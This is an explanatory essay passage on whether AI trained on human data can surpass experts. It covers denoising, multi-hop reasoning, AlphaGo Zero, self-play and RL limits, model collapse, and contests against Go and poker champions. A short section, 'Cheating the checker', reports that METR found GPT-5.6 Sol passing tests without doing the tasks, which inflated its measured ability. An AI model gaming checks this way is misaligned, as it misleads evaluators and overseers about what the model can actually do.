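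At a temperature near zero, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than anyone whose games they had learned from. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from.

For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder. Players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many blunders.

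Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model didn't improve in the same way because stronger players don't differ enough. In common positions, the variety of moves people played fell as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player falls short of a 2000 player because of things they don't know, and the other players voting don't know them either. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that many games shared.

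If the explanation is right, voting helps less as the teachers get better, so it is a poor way to surpass the best expert, who makes few random mistakes. The ratings in the experiment were also modest, and the model with the 1000 limit was still weaker than Stockfish's lowest level. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability or reason in new ways.

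### Learning from whoever knows the subject

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect denoising and describes two other routes. In selection, a model answers each question as the people who know that subject would, so it answers questions about codes like a cryptographer and questions about treaties like a lawyer. In generalisation, it combines what different people know to answer a question none of them could answer alone. For example, it might use what a cryptographer and a lawyer know to work out whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

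Selection is closest to the breadth condition. The proof that an exact copy can't win assumed that all experts are equally likely to answer each question. In reality, cardiologists write much of the text about hearts. Let $g(i \mid x)$ be the share of the text on question $x$ that comes from expert $i$. A model that copies the text exactly now learns

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x),$$

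which gives more weight to the people who write most about the subject. If they are also the people who know most about it, even an exact copy can beat every one of its teachers.

Suppose two experts each score 0.9 in their own field and 0.5 in the other's. Questions from the two fields are equally common, and 80% of the text on each field comes from its expert. The learner then scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$ in each field.

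| | Field A | Field B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Expert in B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Learner | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Panel of both experts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The learner scores higher than each person overall, but lower than each of them in their own field and lower than the panel. If the experts wrote all the text on their own fields, the learner would tie with the panel. If they wrote only half of it, the learner would score 0.70, no better than either person.

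Adding more fields increases the learner's lead over individuals. With ten fields and ten experts, each person averages $(0.9 + 9 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.54$. If outsiders still score 0.5 and write 20% of the text, the learner stays at 0.82, below the panel's 0.90, however many fields there are. A medical trial that compares a system with one doctor is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do against several specialists.

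Whether the learner can do better by always picking its most probable answer depends on why the experts miss one question in ten. If they know the answers but slip at random, the learner gets everything right and beats the panel. If each expert has fixed false beliefs about a tenth of their field, the learner repeats those beliefs and ties with the panel at 0.90.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition that must hold for an exact copy of two experts, $a$ and $b$, to beat both:

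$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the score expert $a$ can expect on question $x$. On average, then, the experts have to write more on the questions where they are better. In the two-field example, the difference in score is 0.4 and the difference in share of the text is 0.6, so the value is 0.24.

The learner differs from $a$ only where it copies $b$, so its lead over $a$ is the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))$. Its lead over $b$ is the average of $g(a \mid x)(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))$. Both leads must be positive for the learner to outdo both teachers, and adding them gives the condition.

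The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the learner's leads over the two experts can have a positive sum even when one of them is negative. Suppose $a$ scores 0.9 in the first field and 0.8 in the second, while $b$ scores 0.5 and 0.7. Expert $a$ writes 80% of the text on the first field and half of the text on the second. The formula gives 0.12, so the condition holds. But when one expert is better in every field, copying the other lowers the learner's score. Here the learner scores 0.82 and 0.75, an average of 0.785, while $a$ averages 0.85.

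Tom Cunningham made the same point earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), arguing that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. He expects imitation to give poor answers on subjects such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. He also suspects that training on answers written by paid non-experts could weaken a model's grasp of specialist knowledge, even though it improves most test scores.

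### Experiments with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested the three routes in an invented world with about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, but replaced the names so that no model could have already learned the facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is", where the correct answer is Galadron Abyss.

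In the denoising experiment, every expert knew a random subset of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. This works because about 20 experts agree on the true answer to a question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many false ones. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert, as the theory predicts.

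To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects, and wrote mostly about those subjects. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels. Accuracy fell when experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

The results show that an ordinary language model can learn in the way the mathematics describes, but not how often real text meets the conditions. For example, the experts' mistakes in the denoising experiment were independent, whereas real people copy one another's mistakes.

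### Combining what no one person knows

Voting and selection return answers that somebody already gave. In a broad field, a learner should also be able to reach new answers by combining what different teachers know. Suppose a rheumatologist knows that a certain drug raises potassium, and a cardiologist knows that high potassium disturbs the heartbeat. It takes both facts to explain why a patient on the drug has an irregular heartbeat.

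Cunningham shows with simple algebra how a learner could answer a question that neither of its teachers can. In his model, the world consists of hidden numbers, and each question asks for a total that adds some of them and subtracts others. Let the hidden numbers be $w_1 = 5$, $w_2 = 2$ and $w_3 = 1$. One person has observed that

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 8 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 4.$$

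She can work out that $w_2$ is 2, but she can't separate $w_1$ from $w_3$. A second person has observed that

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 8 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 6.$$

He can work out that $w_3$ is 1, but he can't separate $w_1$ from $w_2$. Neither of them can calculate $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$. A learner with both sets of observations can find all three numbers and calculate that the answer is 2.

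This depends on people recording only what they observed. Cunningham conjectures that if both people also wrote down their guesses about every other question, the learner would learn an average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each person on the questions that person had observed.

The algebra also assumes that the learner will combine the observations. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model does this, using questions that need two facts. For example, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know who governs Galadron Abyss. Answering who governs the place where Glimmerhold died requires both facts. They trained a model with a billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 statements that each combined two facts known to the same expert. Each test question combined facts from two different experts.

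| Method | Two-expert questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Baseline that uses shortcuts and combines nothing | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-fact examples | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts also rephrased in several ways | 37% |
| Writing out the linking name before the answer | over 60% |

One shortcut is to name the most common answer of the right kind, such as the person who governs the most places. The model recalled almost all of the individual facts, so its trouble was in combining two of them.

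Abreu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect more. A model could memorise each two-fact answer, which requires one entry per answer, or store the single facts and combine them when needed, which requires one entry per fact plus some fixed overhead. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should start to combine facts once the two-fact examples outnumber the single facts by more than the overhead. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, yet the model answered only about a third of the questions. Either the overhead is large, or training favours the simpler solution less strongly than the argument assumes.

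Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in later training, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Physics of Language Models*, the best models with 8 billion parameters answered about half of very simple two-fact questions. Most of their advantage over other models disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were present.

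Larger models do better, though not reliably. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested several on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that required two facts and 34% of those that required three, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

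Researchers have proposed several explanations for the failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model often retrieves the linking name correctly, but the later stages of its network don't use it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failures to how later training stores a fact, which lets the model give the fact as an answer but not use it to start another step. Storing the facts in a different form largely solved the problem in the paper's experiments. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, changed the network so that it passes the linking name into a second round of processing. Two of their three designs answered almost every question correctly when trained only to predict the answers. When they trained the network to predict every word, as developers do with language models, its accuracy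 rose and then declined.

A model that can write out its reasoning avoids much of the difficulty. Abreu and colleagues point out that once the model names the link, it has to select rather than generalise, because each step is something that one expert knew. Putting the relevant facts in the prompt helps even more. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models without written reasoning. From memory, they answered 37–64% of two-fact questions correctly, although they knew every fact. With the facts in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, they got at least 94% right on chains of up to three facts. On chains of six facts, one model fell to 29% and the other two did no better than chance.

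For a system that can look things up and reason in writing, the weak result of 34% is probably too pessimistic. But medicine is harder than these tests in another way. A question about the place where Glimmerhold died specifies which facts to connect, whereas for a patient with a rash and an irregular heartbeat, the system has to work out which two of its many facts belong together.

### What it would take to beat the panel

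Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance, based on the size of the errors people and machines make. The weak grade requires a smaller error than the average person's. The medium grade requires a smaller error than that of everyone's answers averaged together. For the strong grade, the machine has to match or beat the best single person, whose error is

$$\min_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[(a - \hat a_i)^2\big],$$

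where $a$ is the right answer and $\hat a_i$ is person $i$'s answer. The super-strong grade compares the machine with whichever person came closest on each question:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i\,(a - \hat a_i)^2\big].$$

The only change is that the person is now chosen separately for each question. This is even harder to beat than a panel, because a real panel has to decide who should answer without knowing who will be right.

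Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three grades by reducing random error and drawing on specialists. To reach the super-strong grade, a model would have to combine knowledge, as in the algebra above, or do one of two other things.

One way is to find a pattern that people missed in their own data. Suppose a model trains on centuries of astronomical records, in which the planets follow a cycle that no astronomer recognised. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model will probably answer as an astronomer would and repeat the astronomers' mistake. But if the user gives it the start of a new record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best continuation is Venus's actual position. The same model could give a human-level or a superhuman answer, depending on the wording. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people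 this way.

The other is to use knowledge that people have but can't put into words, such as what makes a text persuasive. A model that learns to predict people's judgements can search for a text that they would rate highly. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on human ratings wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. It is unclear whether the human writers were trying to meet the criteria that the raters used. The method also goes beyond imitation, because it trains the model on scores.

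In 2023, Cunningham could not name a clear question that a language model could answer and no human could. Part of the difficulty is that many tests treat human answers as the truth. If a model recognises a dog that every human labeller missed in a blurred photo, the test marks it wrong. To detect performance above the best human, researchers need an independent record of the right answer, such as what was in the photo.

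Abreu and colleagues say that their three routes don't cover the discovery of new skills. In denoising and selection, at least one teacher must already give the right answer some of the time. In generalisation, the teachers must know the separate facts. None of the three would produce the winning Go move that no expert had played.

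## Training experiments with and without human examples

Researchers can measure how much a system needs human examples by training the same network with and without them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals (Google DeepMind, 2017), but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict people's moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server, and built a similar player around it.

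| After three days of training | On human games | By self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | ahead at first | ahead within 24 hours |

The self-play network was worse at guessing what a professional would do next and much better at playing Go. A player stronger than the professionals has to disagree with them about some moves, so success at predicting them stops being a good sign of strength. (The paper's text states that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but the paper's own table gives the figures above.)

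The human-trained network learned from amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how strong a network that imitated the best professionals would have become. The comparison is also between self-play and imitation alone, although earlier versions of AlphaGo had combined the two.

The best-known result is AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours and AlphaGo Lee for several months. The win is weaker evidence about the effect of human data because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games, two design improvements added about 600 Elo points each. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

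AlphaGo Master is better evidence on whether human examples do lasting harm. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started by imitating human games and received some hand-made descriptions of the board. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with Master's 4,858, and won 89 of 100 games against it. So a program that started with human examples also became far stronger than the best humans after self-play. Training without them brought a further gain, though the hand-made descriptions may account for part of the difference.

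Much of this strength came from search. Without search, the network in the larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that people learn early, so its strength didn't come from going through the human stages of learning faster.

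People still supplied the rules, a scoring method that works even when a game stops early, the grid layout of the board, and the fact that a rotated position is equivalent to the original. They also chose a network design from image recognition, but nobody intervened during training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Chess programs were already superhuman, but programmers had tuned them so closely to chess that adapting one to another game took much work. The new program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go with the same method and beat a champion program in each.

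### From board games to language models

A Go program can start from random moves because every game has a winner, so even the first games contain successes to learn from. A language model that wrote random words would almost never solve an equation, so developers start with a model already trained on human text. "Zero" in the name of such a system means that it does without some other kind of human data.

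DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model (2025) without showing it worked solutions. People still wrote the problems and answers that the model practised on, but a program checked its final answers or ran its code. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could practise on mathematical problems without being given the answers. A language model translated the problems from ordinary language into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Some translations were wrong, but the program still accepted only valid proofs, so the errors could waste practice time without rewarding false mathematics.

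In Absolute Zero and R-Zero (both 2025), the models also write their own tasks. An Absolute Zero model might write a short program and an input, then practise predicting the output. Python runs the program to find the right answer. R-Zero uses one model to set mathematics problems and another to solve them, and it counts the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver makes the same mistake on most attempts, R-Zero rewards the mistake.

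*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to tasks that take many steps, such as using several phone apps to settle a bill. Inventing a good task is hard without knowing what the apps contain, so one model, the proposer, explores them first. It might find an unpaid share of a dinner, pay it and add a reminder. It then writes an instruction for what it has just done, and the system saves the resulting state of the apps. A second model, the solver, starts from the original state with only the instruction, and succeeds if it leaves the apps in the saved state. The difficulty part of the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

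The table shows what each system starts with and where its tasks and feedback come from.

| System | Starting point | Tasks | Rules or environment | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Random network | Games against itself | Rules written by people | The rules |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model trained on human text | Problems written by people | A program that can run code | Answers and tests from people |
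| AlphaProof | Network trained on human text and proofs | Human problems, translated by a model | Lean, built by people | Proof checker |
| Absolute Zero | Language model | Written by the model | Python | Running the code |
| R-Zero | Language model | Written by a second model | None | Most common answer |
| Explorer-Zero | Language model | Written by a second model after exploring | Simulated home, science lessons and apps, built by people | Match with a saved state |

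Only the two game programs use no human text. In the other rows, people supplied much less of the practice material, but they still supplied much of the knowledge the model starts with.

### How well self-set tasks work

In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) compared tasks the models set themselves with tasks set by humans, using models already trained to follow instructions. They gave every method the same number of problems with solutions. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

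| Further training | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 29.9 |
| 7,473 human school problems | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| 7,500 human competition problems | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| R-Zero | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| OpenSIR | 29.6 | 33.1 |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero improved both models, but by less than the human problems did. They lowered the average in three of four cases on two models that had already had extensive training in reasoning. Kwan and colleagues attribute this to the models repeatedly setting problems about familiar ideas.

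Their own method, OpenSIR, starts from the single problem "What is 1+1?" and gives extra reward for new problems that differ from all the earlier ones. This reward nearly doubled the range of mathematical concepts that the problems covered. Training with OpenSIR beat training on either set of human problems, even though OpenSIR checks answers only by majority vote. However, the human sets are a fairly weak comparison, since they contain ordinary problems that the models may have largely mastered already. OpenSIR also has a separate reward for problems that the model can solve fairly consistently. Without it, the model set harder and harder problems, more of which were invalid, and it learned less well.

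Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for tasks with many steps. The household and science results are for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the app results for one with 30 billion.

| Further training | Household tasks | Science tasks | App tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
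| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Here, training on the human tasks gave better results in all three environments. For apps, the difference was 3 points, about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model. The human tasks also came from the same collections as the test tasks, which probably favoured them. They had taken a lot of work to make, with five months reported for the app environment.

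Models trained on both kinds of task performed best. Some of this gain may come from extra training, because they had 200 steps of self-play before their 150 steps on human tasks.

Explorer-Zero's results depended heavily on its tasks and checker. In a simpler version, the proposer wrote each task without exploring, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts counted as correct. After training this way, the model got only 4.8% of the science tasks right, worse than with no training. When the proposer carried out its own task first and saved the result, the score rose to 24.7%. The experiment changed the tasks and the checker together, so it can't separate their effects.

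The remaining improvement, to 42.9%, came from partial credit. As the proposer works, it marks intermediate steps, and a solver that fails the whole task still gets credit for the steps it completed. This makes it less likely that a whole batch gets the same score and teaches nothing. Suppose a failed attempt is equally likely to complete none, one or two of the steps. The chance that eight failed attempts all get the same score is then

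$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{2187},$$

so the model almost always has something to learn from. In the app environment, partial credit reduced the share of attempts with no reward from 39% to about 22% by the end of training.

These experiments show that machines can take over much of the work of setting and marking tasks from people, at least for small models. None of them compared the models with people, so they don't show whether the resulting systems approach the best human experts.

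### Does practice add ability?

These language models are all first trained on human text, so reinforcement learning might only bring out what the base model could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@k measures reliability when $k$ is 1, and the range of problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

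An invented example shows why the two can move in opposite directions. A base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one run, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts gradually fell.

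Lucky guesses could explain such a result, because mathematics checkers often test only the final answer. The researchers therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the base model found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a random guess rarely passes every test.

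They then measured the probability that the base model would produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it was high. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers only two problems. Six different reinforcement-learning methods gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts.

If this were all that happened, a language model practising with a checker would become more reliable at things it had picked up from human text but would learn little that was new. That would be a serious problem for the idea that such practice can make a model better than human experts.

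Part of the dispute depends on what "could already do" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as everything it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But a model that gives every possible word some probability will eventually write any solution, so under this definition training could never expand the boundary. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could have played a perfect game by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, few enough for a developer to run.

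*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some problems the starting model had failed on every attempt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training has two phases. The model first carries out familiar steps more consistently, and later explores new ways to plan a solution. If so, researchers who stop early would see only the first phase. *CoScale-RL* (2026), however, describes widening the range of problems a model can solve as difficult without a large collection of worked solutions.

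*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that models gain and lose abilities at the same time. It tracked individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the gains didn't show in the total. When the researchers trained only on problems in the lowest success group, the model could solve a wider range of problems on difficult tests than the base model could.

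*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes more bluntly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. In its experiment, the score of a model with 14 billion parameters rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 0.667 to 0.633 with 64 attempts. Those scores would match solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that searches for information over many steps. The trained model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. It was trained only on questions that the base model sometimes got right, yet it solved some that the base model had always failed. However, in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base models often needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

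A little outside help may be enough to move the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score for 256 attempts by 0.5 points. In a second version, they found problems that each model could barely solve or had just failed to solve, gave it a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated the whole procedure three times, and the average score for 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models. The worked solutions gave the models a first success to build on, but they had to come from a person or model that could solve those problems, and a system already ahead of every expert has no such teacher.

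A model may be able to improve without a teacher by combining skills it already has. For example, it might know how to factor an expression and how to count arrangements, but never use both on one problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine existing skills, and the models also did this in new settings. It also cites work in which models became better at carrying out solutions but remained weak at planning them, so they still could not solve unfamiliar problems. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), it is unclear how far models can learn completely new skills through reinforcement learning.

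*OMEGA* (2025) tested the harder case of mathematics problems that require a different strategy from the ones in training. Training raised a model's accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In one case where the base model had done unusually well, training lowered its accuracy.

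Most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they are a poor guide to what the largest developers can achieve. They do support the limited conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes reliable, and that it adds new abilities slowly while weakening some old ones. That can still be enough to surpass an expert. If a base model finds, once in 10,000 attempts, a proof that no mathematician has found, training that makes such proofs routine would put it ahead of mathematicians. Problems that need an idea the base model never produces are much harder.

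### Machine-generated text without a checker

All of these experiments use some signal to select which attempts to reinforce, even if it is only a majority vote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used no such filter. They trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The models got worse with each generation, and rare material disappeared first.

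A small calculation shows why. Say one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences that the current one has written. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

If that happens, later models cannot learn about the disease, because they train only on text that never mentions it. The loss matters especially in a broad field like medicine, where much of an expert's value lies in recognising rare cases.

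Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When they added each generation's output to the original human text instead of replacing it, the models didn't collapse. In a simple statistical model that they analysed, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If all the data stays, the error after $n$ generations is at most

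$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2} < \tfrac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first model, however many generations follow.

This answers the worry that machine-generated text will inevitably ruin future models. It doesn't show that such text makes them better, let alone that it can help them surpass experts.

### When the other players are human

Self-play can also fail when the checker is perfect. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they use their moves to signal whom they want to support or attack. The rules are exact and a computer can score every game, as in Go.

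In a two-player game like Go, a strategy that is strong enough against every reply works against any opponent. In a seven-player game, success depends on what the other players expect. Similarly, self-driving cars that practised only with copies of themselves might all learn to drive on the left, which would work among themselves but fail in France, where people drive on the right.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), researchers at the company now called Meta trained a program to play Diplomacy purely by self-play. It was very strong in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did badly among programs that had learned from human play, because its way of playing didn't fit theirs.

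In later work, they trained a program to win without straying too far from human behaviour. If $\pi$ is the program's way of choosing moves, $\tau$ is a model that imitates people and $u$ is the result of the game, training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau).$$

The second term measures how far the program's choices differ from human ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary self-play, and a very large $\lambda$ gives imitation. A program trained with a value in between did well against human players.

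Language models have a mild form of the same problem. R1-Zero's written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages, because its reward depended on correct answers and a basic format. DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, on some readable examples before reinforcement learning. Human data may therefore stay useful for work that involves other people, such as negotiating, teaching or explaining a diagnosis, even if it isn't needed to find the right answer.

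### Cheating the checker

As models become more capable, they also get better at finding ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

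The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. For a person working 40 hours a week, that is the difference between a day and a half of work and nearly seven weeks. METR didn't regard its figures as robust, so neither is a good estimate of the model's real ability. But someone who trusted only the automatic tests could conclude that the model had surpassed people on work it had never done.

METR was measuring a finished model, but developers use similar tests in training, which can then reinforce such tricks.

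## Contests against champions

Automatic tests can make a system look better than it is, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A contest against a champion is harder to misread. The opponent is a named person whom others in the field accept as one of the best, both sides agree on the rules beforehand, and anyone can look up the result. Unlike a benchmark, whose questions are fixed, a champion can also change tactics during a match to exploit a weakness.

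Each contest tests a narrow task in a fixed format, so it is useful evidence about the data condition but provides little evidence about breadth. Most contests are short, and few give both sides equal resources. The version of AlphaGo that played the champion Lee Sedol used 48 specialised chips spread over many machines, according to Silver and colleagues, while Lee had only his own memory and calculation.

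### Go and poker

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that Go programs had been stuck at about the level of strong amateurs for years, and that specialists expected grandmaster play to take at least another ten years.

Five games is a small sample. If two players are equally strong, the chance that a particular one wins at least four games out of five is

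$$\frac{5+1}{2^5} \approx 19\%.$$

Later results are much harder to explain by luck. AlphaGo beat another champion, Ke Jie, in 2017. AlphaGo Master went 60–0 against professionals, which would happen about once in a billion billion tries if the players were equally strong.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that became famous as Move 37. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Silver recalling that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Silver, who led the project and so is not a neutral source, credits the move with winning the game. AlphaGo had begun by learning from human games, but it found a move that experts would have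 marked as an error.

Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. In 2017, the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, after an earlier program had lost a match in 2015. Noam Brown, who led the team, says players usually see an opponent's cards in about a third of hands. The professionals lost to Libratus even though, at the end of each day, his team gave them a log of every hand it had held.

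Libratus often made bets far larger than the pot. With 100 dollars in the pot, a professional would usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or perhaps 150 when playing boldly. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. An opponent with the second-best possible hand had to decide whether the program held the best hand or was bluffing. Brown recalls professionals thinking for five minutes over such decisions.

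### What the professionals learned

Good players had avoided these "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. According to Brown, overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker, and professionals now train with programs.

Experts don't always copy strategies that work. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. As Germany, which people usually play with armies, it built mainly fleets and gambled that France wouldn't attack. As England, it once gave up its whole homeland, later attacked back into it and finished in a very strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that he now fights harder for easily defended regions, as the program does. He thinks he would probably score better on average with its German opening, but he doesn't use it because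 he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

In Go, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for changes in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", which is how much the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. They treated each group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network, and used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, to estimate how closely the fate of one was tied to the fate of another. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links. If $n$ groups all affect each other with strength $w$, it equals

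$$(n-1)\,w,$$

so it is high when many fights are entangled and low when players can settle each one separately.

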